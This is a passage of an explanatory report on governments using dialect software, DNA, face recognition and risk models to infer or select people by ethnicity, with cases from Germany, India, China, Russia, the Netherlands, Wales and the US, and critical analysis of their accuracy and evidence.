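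Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains the procedure. An asylum seeker without reliable identity documents describes a picture over the telephone for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Farsi and five Arabic dialects, and returns probabilities, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. A report of the result goes into the applicant's file, and officials can use it to ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

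The software infers a dialect, which officials treat as a proxy for a region and then for a country. BAMF's internal instruction, *Dienstanweisung für das AVS Sprachbiometrie*, allows voice analysis only for determining the state or region of origin. That limit is a rule for staff, so another authority with enough recordings of a minority's speech could use the same technique to look for members of that minority.

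In November 2023, the German government told members of parliament that BAMF had used the software 29,632 times in 2022 and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023 (*Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*). It also reported that, in tests, the software recognised Arabic dialects correctly about 87 per cent of the time, up from about 80 per cent in 2017. Verfassungsblog gives a more recent figure of up to 85 per cent.

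When asked how often the results were wrong in real cases, the German government said there was no "error rate" in that sense, because a result is only one of several indications of origin. It reported that the software's results did not support the applicant's account in 19 per cent of cases in the first half of 2023, but warned that these data, which staff had entered by hand, were of limited reliability.

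Together, the two percentages suggest that most of the contradictions officials recorded could be mistakes. Suppose that 7 out of every 100 applicants give a false origin and the software catches all of them. If it also misjudges 13 per cent of the other 93, it wrongly contradicts about 12 honest people. That makes 19 contradictions per 100 applicants, the share that officials recorded, and 12 of them would be mistakes. The real proportion could be lower, because a wrongly identified dialect may still be spoken in the country the applicant named. BAMF has published nothing that would show the real proportion.

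The errors are probably more common for some groups than for others. According to Verfassungsblog, people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries may not speak any of the dialects in a pure form. Officials use the software when someone's origin is in doubt, so these people are also more likely to be tested with it. For an applicant without papers, dialect may also be the main evidence apart from their own account. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

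Mark Liberman, an American computational linguist, directs the consortium that supplies most of BAMF's training data. He told AlgorithmWatch, in *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he stressed that he was no expert on those languages. BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

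BAMF also has software that predicts an Arabic speaker's country of origin from their name, based on about a billion names. It performs much worse by the office's own count. In 2022, according to the German government, its reports supported the applicant's account in 26 per cent of cases, failed to support it in 25 per cent, and gave no verifiable indication in 49 per cent. Because the reports fail to support applicants about as often as they support them, an unsupportive report is weak evidence against any one applicant.

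### Maharashtra's planned tool

In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, chief minister of the Indian state of Maharashtra, said his government was developing an AI tool with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to identify "illegal Bangladeshis". The project has a budget of 30 million rupees, according to *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* (Gupta, 2026). The tool would analyse speech patterns, tone and word choice to help police with initial screening. It is also meant to identify Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people who have fled persecution in Myanmar.

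Little beyond the announcement is confirmed. The institute's spokesperson refused to answer questions from the Indian news site Scroll, and the state's information technology minister said he did not have the "finer details". Neither the government nor the institute has said what recordings the developers are using. Fadnavis expected the tool to take another six months, and reports up to March 2026 describe it as still in development.

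Reports of the tool's accuracy conflict. *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* (Maitra, 2026) gives an error rate of 60 per cent, but The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify ‘illegal Bangladeshis’* quotes Fadnavis as saying it had a "success rate of up to 60%". Nobody has explained how the developers measured the success rate.

If the tool chose between "Indian" and "Bangladeshi" at random, it would be right half the time. Suppose the police screen 100,000 Bengali speakers, 5,000 of them Bangladeshi nationals, and the tool is right 60 per cent of the time for both groups. It would flag 3,000 Bangladeshis and 38,000 Indian citizens as Bangladeshi. About 7 per cent of the people flagged would be Bangladeshi, compared with 5 per cent of everyone screened, so the tool would give the police almost no new information, but it would give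 them an official-looking reason for suspicion.

More training data might raise the score, but the border does not follow dialect boundaries. Millions of people moved from what is now Bangladesh to India after the partition of 1947 and the war of 1971, and took their dialects with them. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist, told Scroll that someone from Nadia district in India speaks like someone from Chuadanga, just across the border. Many people in India's north-east speak Sylheti, the dialect of the Sylhet district of Bangladesh.

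Critics disagree about which people the tool would pick out. Hossain says Hindus and Muslims from the same area share a dialect. Maitra argues that the speech of Bengali Muslims in India tends to be closer to Bangladeshi usage, so the tool would in effect select people by religion. Both accounts imply that the tool would flag many Indian citizens as foreigners.

The police would check documents after the voice test, which is a safeguard for people who have documents and a chance to show them. But recent practice gives little reason to rely on it. In a June 2025 case that involved no AI tool, Scroll reports, the Maharashtra police detained four men from the Indian state of West Bengal, who were then pushed into Bangladesh and later brought back.

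### DNA and ancestry

DNA can give better evidence of ancestry than a voice or a face. Human genomes are almost identical, but they vary at millions of positions, and some variants are more common in some populations than in others. Software estimates ancestry by comparing a sample with a reference panel, a collection of DNA from people whose origins researchers have recorded.

The reasoning resembles BISG. Suppose 60 per cent of the copies of a gene in population A have a certain variant, compared with 30 per cent in population B. Finding one copy of the variant favours A by two to one. Ten independent findings of the same strength would favour A by 1,024 to one. In a real sample some of the evidence favours the other population, but with enough positions in the genome the software can usually separate people whose ancestors came from different continents.

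Neighbouring peoples are much harder to separate. By the usual estimates, 85 per cent or more of human genetic variation is between individuals of the same population. Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Uzbeks all have a mixture of East and West Eurasian ancestry. Geneticists may be able to tell such groups apart on average but still assign many individuals to the wrong one.

The result also depends on which populations the panel includes. If a person's population is missing, the software will match them to the nearest one in the panel. Collecting more samples from a minority improves medical research on its members but also makes them easier to find.

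Even a perfect ancestry test would not measure ethnicity, since an adopted child may belong fully to a group with which they share no recent ancestors. Ancestry does not establish citizenship either. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot project that used DNA and isotope tests to check whether asylum seekers who said they were Somali came from elsewhere. Alec Jeffreys, the inventor of DNA fingerprinting, objected that people move, so assigning someone to a population does not establish their nationality. The agency later dropped the project. CERD, the UN committee on racial discrimination, has since condemned DNA profiling by states and police.

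DNA is far more reliable for identifying close relatives than for inferring ethnicity. An authority that already knows one person belongs to a minority, perhaps from an identity card, can use a large DNA database to find that person's parents, children and siblings without inferring anyone's ethnicity from their genes.

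## Surveillance systems built to flag an ethnic group

Most of the public evidence on Uyghur detection consists of test reports, manuals and tenders. These can prove that a company tested an ethnic alert or that an authority wanted to buy one, but not that the police detained anyone because of such an alert. The best evidence on detentions concerns a larger system in Xinjiang, which flags people for many reasons.

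### The Huawei and Megvii test

In January 2018 Huawei, China's biggest technology company, wrote a report on how well Megvii's face recognition software ran on Huawei's cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform. Huawei verified dozens of "basic functions" and recorded a pass for one called "Uyghur alert". The software also passed a separate check of whether it could determine ethnicity from a face.

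Huawei marked the report confidential but left it on its European website, where IPVM found it through a Google search in 2020. Huawei deleted the report soon after IPVM asked about it, and replied that this was "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and reported no answer. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the report on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander".

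Huawei's reply may be true, since the report does not mention police installing the software anywhere. But companies usually run this kind of test so that customers can buy two products together. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product and mentioned a completed joint test, though IPVM could not establish that it was the same one. The word "basic" also suggests that the alert was a standard part of Megvii's software, not a special order.

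Huawei lost some goodwill in Europe because of the story. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal, and a vice-president of Huawei Denmark resigned, saying he could not explain the alert.

### Patents and product manuals

In January 2021 IPVM published a set of Chinese patent applications that mention Uyghurs or ethnic minorities. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had filed the one that lists Han and Uyghur as categories six months after the Megvii test. Huawei told IPVM that Uyghur detection "should never have become part of" the application and that it was amending the text, according to The Next Web (2021). Weeks earlier, Huawei had said that it did not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". Megvii said that it would withdraw one application because people could misunderstand its wording, and that another predated its 2019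 code of ethics, Biometric Update reports.

A patent application is weak evidence of a product, because companies often describe uses that they never build. Alibaba's patent mentions race and ethnicity only in passing, after an example about checking staff attendance. Applications from Megvii in June 2019 and SenseTime in July 2019 are stronger evidence. Healy notes that both described sorting people into "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown". Two competitors are unlikely to have invented that odd list separately within a month, so both probably followed a common specification.

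Manuals for software developers are stronger evidence because they document functions that a customer's programmers can use. A guide from the cloud company Kingsoft included a sample face that the software judged to be Uyghur with 48.7 per cent confidence. One of Alibaba's guides described a function for detecting "whether [the face] is a minority (Uyghur)", as if the two words meant the same. IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* describes a guide to a security platform for housing estates. A camera cannot detect someone's religion, so the religion entry would have to come from a form or an official file.

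The evidence against Dahua became stronger over a few months. In November 2020, IPVM found a Uyghur category in Dahua's developer software, and Dahua denied selling an ethnicity function, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. In February 2021, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times reported that Dahua's own support documents for its police platform referred to "real-time Uyghur warnings". The warnings need equipment that can "support reporting Uighur attributes", according to the Los Angeles Times.

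A company has little reason to write such instructions for a function its customers cannot get, so the documents are good evidence that Dahua offered the warnings to police forces. They are weaker evidence that any force received one. Biometric Update reported this as fact in its headline, but the Los Angeles Times did not.

### Ethnicity in Chinese technical standards

Technical standards govern what Chinese authorities ask for in public tenders, and therefore what suppliers build. A 2017 draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security called for face recognition systems to include "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". Dahua's developer software listed the same function with identical wording and punctuation, under the same heading, which is good evidence that the company built it to the ministry's specification.

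IPVM could not find a final version of the draft. A similar standard from the same year, GA/T 1400.3—2017, requires systems to detect "ethnicity" and "skin color" but does not specify an ethnic group. Healy lists three more standards with the same or similar requirements: GA/T 1756-2020, DB41/T 1514—2017 and DB4403/T 43—2020.

The police database standard that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 appears to come from Shenzhen, not from Xinjiang as Healy says. The digits after "DB" in a local standard's number identify the place that issued it. This standard has 4403, the code for Shenzhen, while Xinjiang's code is 65. Shenzhen is a technology centre next to Hong Kong, thousands of kilometres from the Uyghur region.

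Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so a police database could copy it from there, and an ethnicity field does not always show that software inferred the entry. The Shenzhen standard does involve inference, because its ethnicity field comes with a confidence score, which a copied entry would not have.

These standards are officially only recommendations, but a supplier of the documents told buyers to treat them as mandatory. Biometric Update reported that Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC ethnicity tracking had become a technical requirement for the ministry's video networks. Healy argues that "ethnicity" in the standards is shorthand for "Uyghur", and the draft and the tenders support this view.

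### Police tenders outside Xinjiang

IPVM found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required Uyghur detection, none of them in Xinjiang. They were in 11 of mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions, from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the south-east coast. Most of the buyers were police forces, including one in Beijing's Chaoyang district. The others included a court in Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, and an armed police unit in Qingdao. One project was a technical upgrade of old housing estates in Suqian.

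The wording of the requirements leaves little doubt that these systems were meant to identify Uyghurs. The Gansu tender called for "automatic labeling of captured faces" by age, gender and ethnicity, with "Han and Uyghur" in brackets. In Suqian, the system had to analyse passers-by for age, ethnicity, gender and glasses, and separately for whether they were Uyghur.

IPVM later wrote that it had identified a dozen police departments "deploying" the technology, but the tenders prove only that public bodies asked for Uyghur detection. They do not prove that a supplier delivered it or that it worked, and they do not identify the suppliers. The real number of such projects is probably higher than 12, because many Chinese tender documents are public only for a limited time.

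Some police forces wanted to follow people they already knew to be Uyghur. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a tender for a map that would show when targets entered "prevention and control" zones, with their exact coordinates. A system like this can work from a list of names, without software that recognises ethnicity in a face.

### Shanghai and the question of current sales

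Suppliers have said they gave up Uyghur detection. Hikvision admitted in 2020 that it had offered minority recognition and said it had cancelled the function, and Alibaba said it had removed its ethnic tag. But in August 2023 The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reported that Hikvision cameras with minority recognition were still on sale.

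The most detailed recent case is in Xuhui, a central district of Shanghai. Table.Media's *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* (2024) revealed a 2023 police tender for software to find Uyghurs. According to a summary by the news agency ANI, the software had to work with 3,700 cameras, alert the authorities in real time, and show where Uyghurs were and whom they met. It also had to recognise glasses and beards, and compare each face with a police database to retrieve more information about the person.

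Table.Media had five such documents, from Shanghai, Chengdu and places in Zhejiang province. All five named Uyghurs and required an alert. The software singled out none of the other 55 ethnic groups that China recognises.

IPVM's *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* cites project documents confirming that the police put the Xuhui system into operation and that 14 police stations have it. One of its purposes is to find Uyghurs unknown to the police. IPVM did not observe the system in use, so the system's accuracy and its effect on people in the district are unknown.

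Almost no Uyghurs live in Xuhui, which makes false alerts a serious problem. Suppose that one passer-by in 10,000 is Uyghur, and that the software catches 90 per cent of Uyghurs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Only about one alert in 560 would be correct. The comparison with the police database could remove many of the false alerts, because a match would let officers look up the person's registered ethnicity. But the software would already have checked the identities of hundreds of people because it had classified them as Uyghur.

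Songjiang, another Shanghai district, with more than 1.5 million residents, has a system that reports Uyghurs who come to the city and foreign journalists who plan to travel to Xinjiang. Introvigne, in the magazine Bitter Winter, cites IPVM's finding that Alibaba supplied it. The system may rely on travel or identity records rather than faces. If so, removing an ethnic tag from Alibaba's image software would have made no difference. The police presented the system as a "case study" for the rest of Shanghai. In their 2023 tender for the project, they wrote that "traditional police work needs to be transformed", according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*.

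There is little evidence of Chinese sales after 2023. Buyers may have lost interest, but they may equally be publishing less. OpenAI found a ChatGPT user drafting a proposal for a Uyghur travel-warning system, which suggests that demand has continued. Outside China, there is direct evidence of a 2025 sale to the city of St Petersburg.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang combine data about residents in a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which sends officials to investigate people. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. In early 2018 the organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use with the platform, then hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it.

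The platform draws on street cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials add details during home visits, including a person's blood type, exact height, and religious and political status. The platform links all of this to the person's identity card number.

The platform's rules seem to be simple. If the person who buys petrol for a car is not its registered owner, an official has to find out why. Other triggers include using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad "for too long" and having a relative who has a new phone number. The app treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also uses more advanced methods, and it doubts that the platform is as sophisticated as the authorities claim.

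When a rule is triggered, the platform sends an official a task on the app. The official questions the person, fills in a form, and records whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app has three instructions for people the platform flags: collect their information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim said that after the police released him from several weeks in detention, he could go where he liked for a week. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. Officers took him to a police station and told him to stay away from public places, saying that they updated the list every day.

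### From flag to detention

Leaked police bulletins in the China Cables, secret Chinese documents that journalists published in 2019, show how many people the authorities detained after the platform flagged them. China Cables' *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) covers one week in June 2017, when the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local officials in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang.

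| What happened to them | People | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |

"Education and training" was the official term for the camps. The bulletin does not account for about 400 people. It also mentions people who had moved away, had died or were using someone else's papers, which may explain some of the 5,508 cases in which officials could not detain someone. Officials sent 87 per cent of the other people to the camps or into criminal detention.

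An official was supposed to check each case, but this seems to have protected very few people, partly because of the instructions officials received. *IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (China Cables, 2019) told them to put any terrorism suspect they could not clear at once into "concentrated training". They had to choose a punishment according to the number and type of tags that the platform had attached to a person, and more tags meant harsher treatment. Anyone they considered unreliable went back into the platform for further monitoring. The app also scored officials on their performance, and those who failed to carry out the campaign risked detention themselves.

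Ethnicity's role in the platform's rules is less clear. Human Rights Watch found that some triggers were religious, such as donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission, but most had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. The platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, yet the people the authorities detained en masse were Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not see whether the platform gave any weight to ethnicity, because it studied the app without logging in or connecting to the central servers.

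The authorities could detain mostly Uyghurs without using an ethnic label. More than nine in ten people in Kashgar and Hotan, two of the four prefectures, are Uyghur. If officials apply harsher rules there than elsewhere, most of the people they detain will be Uyghur, even if no rule mentions ethnicity.

### Cameras in Xinjiang

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. CETC also controls Hikvision, whose cameras feed data into the platform, though Hikvision is not known to have helped design it. Hikvision won several police contracts in Xinjiang, one of which required a face recognition camera at the entrance to each of Moyu county's 967 mosques.

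In Xinjiang, Hikvision agreed to finance, build and run some surveillance projects for years, with one contract lasting until 2040. Dahua agreed to build and operate a surveillance network in Yarkant county for nine years, at a cost of 686 million dollars. Hikvision has claimed that it does not know or control how the authorities use its technology in Xinjiang, but this is hard to believe because the company runs some of these systems itself.

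Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) reports that IPVM found cases in the Xinjiang Police Files, a leak of police data from the region, where footage from Hikvision equipment had led the police to detain specific Uyghurs. Some of the cameras could be traced by serial number. Ovalbek Turdakun, a Christian from the Kyrgyz minority whom the authorities held for ten months, said that guards used Hikvision cameras to watch his cell around the clock and gave orders over loudspeakers if prisoners stood up or spoke.

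This evidence connects cameras to detentions more directly than any other case does, but it does not show that an ethnic alert led to the detentions. The police could have picked these people out by facial recognition or through the IJOP. In a mostly Uyghur county, an alert for Uyghurs would go off for almost everyone and be of little use to the police. Ethnic alerts are more useful in cities like Shanghai, where few people are Uyghur, but the evidence there shows only that the system was installed.

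### St Petersburg

In February 2025 Oleg Kapitanov, the St Petersburg official in charge of interethnic relations, announced that the city's cameras would soon recognise ethnicity. The city had bought a licence for 38.4 million roubles (about $434,000) to cover 8,000 of its 102,000 cameras, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Kapitanov said the system would prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* (2025) links the plan to the wave of hostility to migrants that followed the 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. After the attack, police across Russia raided migrants' homes and workplaces.

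The system was operating by the time the city held preliminary hearings on its 2026–2028 budget. According to The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the "ethnic affiliation"*, Igor Nikonov, a senior official in the city's information technology committee, said at the hearings that about 50,000 cameras had the function. This is six times the number in the original plan, and the city has not explained the difference. Nikonov said that the software distinguishes six types of people, including people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia, Europeans, and people of African descent.

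The system seems to select places rather than individuals. It generates statistical reports, according to www1.ru's *Ethnic Test via Video* (2025), and Nikonov said that it detects "concentrations of certain groups" in particular districts. The police then decide what to do. One use is to look for overcrowded flats where large numbers of migrants are registered. Choosing districts this way is still ethnic selection, even without alerts about particular passers-by, because a raid on a district affects the people who live there.

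Russian officials doubted that the idea made sense. Valery Fadeev, who chairs the president's human rights council, called it degrading and pointed out that Russian passports do not state ethnicity. Konstantin Zatulin, a member of parliament, asked how a recording could reveal someone's nationality.

The categories are also a poor fit for the city's stated purpose of monitoring migrants, because millions of people from the Caucasus are Russian citizens. The maker of Face Intellect, a Russian face recognition product, told IPVM that its software could not tell Central Asian migrants from local citizens. The company promised a new version with ethnicity analysis switched off.

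The city bought the licence from a company called Hitech-Integratsiya, but it is not clear who developed the software. The city had published no results by the budget hearings, and no evidence links the system to a particular raid or arrest.

### New York and São Paulo

In 2018 the American news site The Intercept reported that IBM had used footage from New York police cameras to develop software that could search for people by skin colour, which is a proxy for ethnicity. The police department said that it had declined this function and had told its testers not to use it. The department stopped using IBM's video software in 2016. The case does not show that the police used the function to search for anyone.

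In 2022 the city of São Paulo published its first tender for Smart Sampa, a large network of cameras with face recognition. The tender required a way to search for people by characteristics including colour. Civil society groups objected, the city suspended the tender, and the later version omitted this requirement.

### Who asked, who supplied and what exposed it

| Case | Who asked for the function | Who supplied it | What exposed it | How far the evidence goes |
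|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur alert, 2018 | Unknown | Megvii, on Huawei equipment | A file on Huawei's website | Tested |
| Uyghur warnings, 2019–2020 | Probably the police ministry, through its draft standard | Dahua | Dahua's support documents | Offered to police |
| 12 Chinese tenders, 2018–2019 | Mostly police forces | Unknown | Procurement records | Requested |
| Xuhui, Shanghai, 2023 | District police | Unknown | Tender and project documents | Installed |
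| IJOP, Xinjiang | Regional authorities | CETC subsidiary | A copy of the app and leaked bulletins | Led to mass detention, but no explicit ethnic rule is known |
| St Petersburg, 2025 | City government | Hitech-Integratsiya | Officials' own announcements | Bought and in operation |
| New York | Unknown; police say they declined it | IBM | The Intercept | Developed, and offered to police |
| São Paulo, 2022 | City government | Nobody | The published tender | Requested, then dropped |

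No regulator or auditor discovered the function in any of these cases. The Chinese cases became known mainly because companies left files online and public bodies published detailed tenders. Companies and public bodies can easily stop publishing such material, and Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua all deleted material after IPVM found it.

The Chinese cases also suggest that a single supplier's promise to stop has limited effect. The state set the requirement, and at least half a dozen companies described ways to meet it. A police force that loses one supplier can turn to another, even when the United States has sanctioned several of them.

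Publicity had its clearest effect in São Paulo, where critics read the requirement before the city had bought anything. St Petersburg had already signed the contract when the public heard about it, and the system went into operation despite objections from the president's human rights council.

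## Ethnic selection through proxies and officers' choices

Police can select people by ethnicity with software that contains no ethnicity label. They can write rules that use proxies, such as a car's licence plate and the route it takes. Officers can also decide by appearance whom to check, and use the software only to identify that person.

### Scoring cars in Roermond

In 2019 and 2020, police in Roermond, a Dutch city on the German border, scored passing cars for how likely the people inside were to have come to shoplift or pick pockets. The city has about 42,000 people, and its outlet shopping centre attracts 8 million visitors a year. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) uses police documents, press reports and an interview with two senior officers to reconstruct how this "Sensing project" worked.

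The ethnic focus came from how the police defined their target. They were looking for "mobile banditry", their term for property crime by travelling foreign groups, which they associated with Eastern Europe. The definition excluded anyone with Dutch nationality. An internal police study also linked such crime to the Roma, although the Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity. The study relied partly on the impressions of police in Bulgaria and Romania. Between 2010 and 2014, Roermond had 1,854 suspects for shoplifting and pickpocketing, of whom 1,106 were Dutch and 313 fitted the definition of mobile banditry.

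Cameras read each car's licence plate and recognised its make, model, age and colour. The police kept the exact scoring rules secret, but Amnesty International concluded that they probably gave points for:

- several people in the car (the police were testing radar sensors to count them)
- a route from Germany towards the shopping centre
- a Romanian or German licence plate
- a small white German rental car, three to five years old
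- a link in police databases to theft, false plates or earlier crime.

A score above a threshold counted as a "hit", which the system sent to patrol officers. They could ignore it or go and look at the car. Officers who went usually looked at the passengers before deciding whether to stop the car, and Amnesty International says the decision depended on the officers' own idea of what a mobile bandit looks like. Dutch traffic law let them stop any car as long as they also checked something like the driver's licence. Dutch police often ask to look in the boot during such stops, and most drivers don't know they can refuse.

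Following up a hit would also raise the car's score on its next visit, because the police database would then connect the car with mobile banditry, even if the people in it had done nothing wrong.

Hardly anything is known about the results. The police admitted to Amnesty International that they could not properly measure whether the project prevented theft. They kept poor records of the stops and had too few officers to follow up many of the hits. According to Neslen (2021), in *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears*, they later gave the shortage of officers as the reason for ending the project.

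A police spokeswoman told Neslen that an Eastern European licence plate "by itself was never enough" to attract attention, and that a person always checked the data. The police had also told Amnesty International in August 2020 that the licence plate rule was inactive because it was too generic. But the other features came from the same profile of Eastern European thieves. The police had said in 2019 that these thieves mostly drove cars with German plates, which would explain the police's interest in German rental cars. The human check was also a weak safeguard, because it gave officers a chance to choose people by their looks.

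### How neutral features add up

Suppose 10,500 cars enter a city in one day, and 500 of them carry members of one ethnic group. The police look for foreign rental cars, cars on a route from the border, and cars with at least three people inside. These features occur in 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the group's cars, respectively, and in 5, 15 and 40 per cent of all other cars.

| Rule | Group's cars selected | Other cars selected | Group's share of selected cars |
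|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rental car | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Route from the border | 300 | 1,500 | 17% |
| Three or more people | 350 | 4,000 | 8% |
| All three | 84 | 30 | 74% |

Each feature alone selects mostly people from outside the group. A rule that requires all three selects mostly members of the group, even though they are in fewer than 5 per cent of the cars. Nobody has to intend this result, and the rule does not mention ethnicity. The last row multiplies the features' percentages, which assumes that the features are independent within each set of cars.

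The real rules in Roermond may have been much less selective. Most visitors to the shopping centre arrive in cars with several people, and cars coming from Germany are common in a border city. Amnesty International criticises the profile as so generic that it produced many false hits. If most hits were ordinary shoppers, much of the ethnic selection would have happened when officers looked through the car window.

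### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a more direct proxy, nationality. Between 2013 and 2019, it used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model combined whether the applicant had Dutch nationality with other facts about the application into a risk score, and an official manually checked the applications with the highest scores. The official did not see why a score was high, so the manual check was a weak safeguard against applications being selected for a bad reason.

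Families could lose their payments during an investigation, and the tax authority made thousands of parents repay large sums, often over small mistakes. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider benefits scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the scandal, since the tax authority also selected families in other ways.

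Nationality is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. It misses members of minorities who have Dutch passports, and it includes foreigners from the majority populations of neighbouring countries. Still, a foreign applicant could receive a higher score than a Dutch applicant in otherwise identical circumstances. An auditor could have found this problem quickly from the list of inputs. The problem in Roermond would have been harder to find, because most of the inputs there described cars.

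### Face scans in South Wales

Officers in South Wales can use a phone app to photograph a person's face and compare it with custody photographs and other police images. The police call this operator-initiated facial recognition. Peters reports in *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app* that the app is for people who are unable or unwilling to give their details, and that more than 500 officers in South Wales and neighbouring Gwent have trained to use it. It has clear benefits when someone is unconscious or missing. The UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes how police used a phone app to identify a person who refused to say who he was, and took him to safety.

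Campaigners obtained figures on these scans through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian published them in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. In 2025 South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those scanned, but about 7 per cent of the area's population and 11 per cent of the people arrested there.

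The Guardian described ethnic minority people as four times more likely than white people to be chosen. Their share of scans is 3.4 times their share of the population, and everyone else's is 0.8 times theirs, which gives a ratio of about four. Using shares of arrests instead of population lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it would continue to review its approach. It pointed out that the number of scans was small and the technology new. It also said that officers base each scan on the circumstances at the time, and that supervisors and the wider force scrutinise how the technology is used.

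The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Of the 271 people officers scanned, about 65 (24 per cent) were from ethnic minorities. Officers would have scanned about 30 if they had matched the ethnic minority share of arrests, and about 19 if they had matched the share of the population. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size gives a range of 19 to 29 per cent, well above both shares.

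The sample is too small to show where the disparity arises. About one scan in ten (roughly 27) was for a suspected missing person. Two more or fewer ethnic minority people in that group would change its minority share by 7 percentage points. A breakdown by officer or police station would be even less reliable.

The figures also cannot show that officers chose people because of their ethnicity. The right comparison group is everyone whom officers had a reason to identify and who could not or would not give their details, but nobody has counted those people. Arrests are an imperfect substitute because only a little over half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail, and because arrests themselves depend on whom the police choose to stop. If officers already stop too many people from minorities, comparing scans with arrests will understate the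 problem.

The app is spreading before anyone has answered these questions. In November 2026, London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of handheld scans with 100 officers, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026). When the Welsh forces launched their app, the group warned that trial data already showed officers were disproportionately scanning ethnic minorities. The group opposes the technology altogether, but the 2025 figures support this warning.

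### Mobile Fortify

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify on a much larger scale. The agents work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* collects government documents and news reports about the app.

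An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a CBP system that verifies travellers' identities. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) says a match gives the agent the person's name and other biographical details. But a match is only a lead, and WIRED reported that the app cannot verify who someone is.

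The rules allow agents to scan almost anyone. An internal email told ICE officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". According to the department's own privacy analysis, agents may scan people regardless of citizenship, ICE does not let them decline, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even when there is no match. By February 2026, ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times, according to WIRED.

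There is no known public breakdown of these scans by ethnicity. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is seeking records of how the app works in practice (*Mobile Fortify FOIA Case*). Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents in Minnesota racially profiled residents, went to places they assumed were immigrant spaces, and collected people's details before knowing their status. This account of how agents select people is plausible, but it comes from advocates and includes no scan records.

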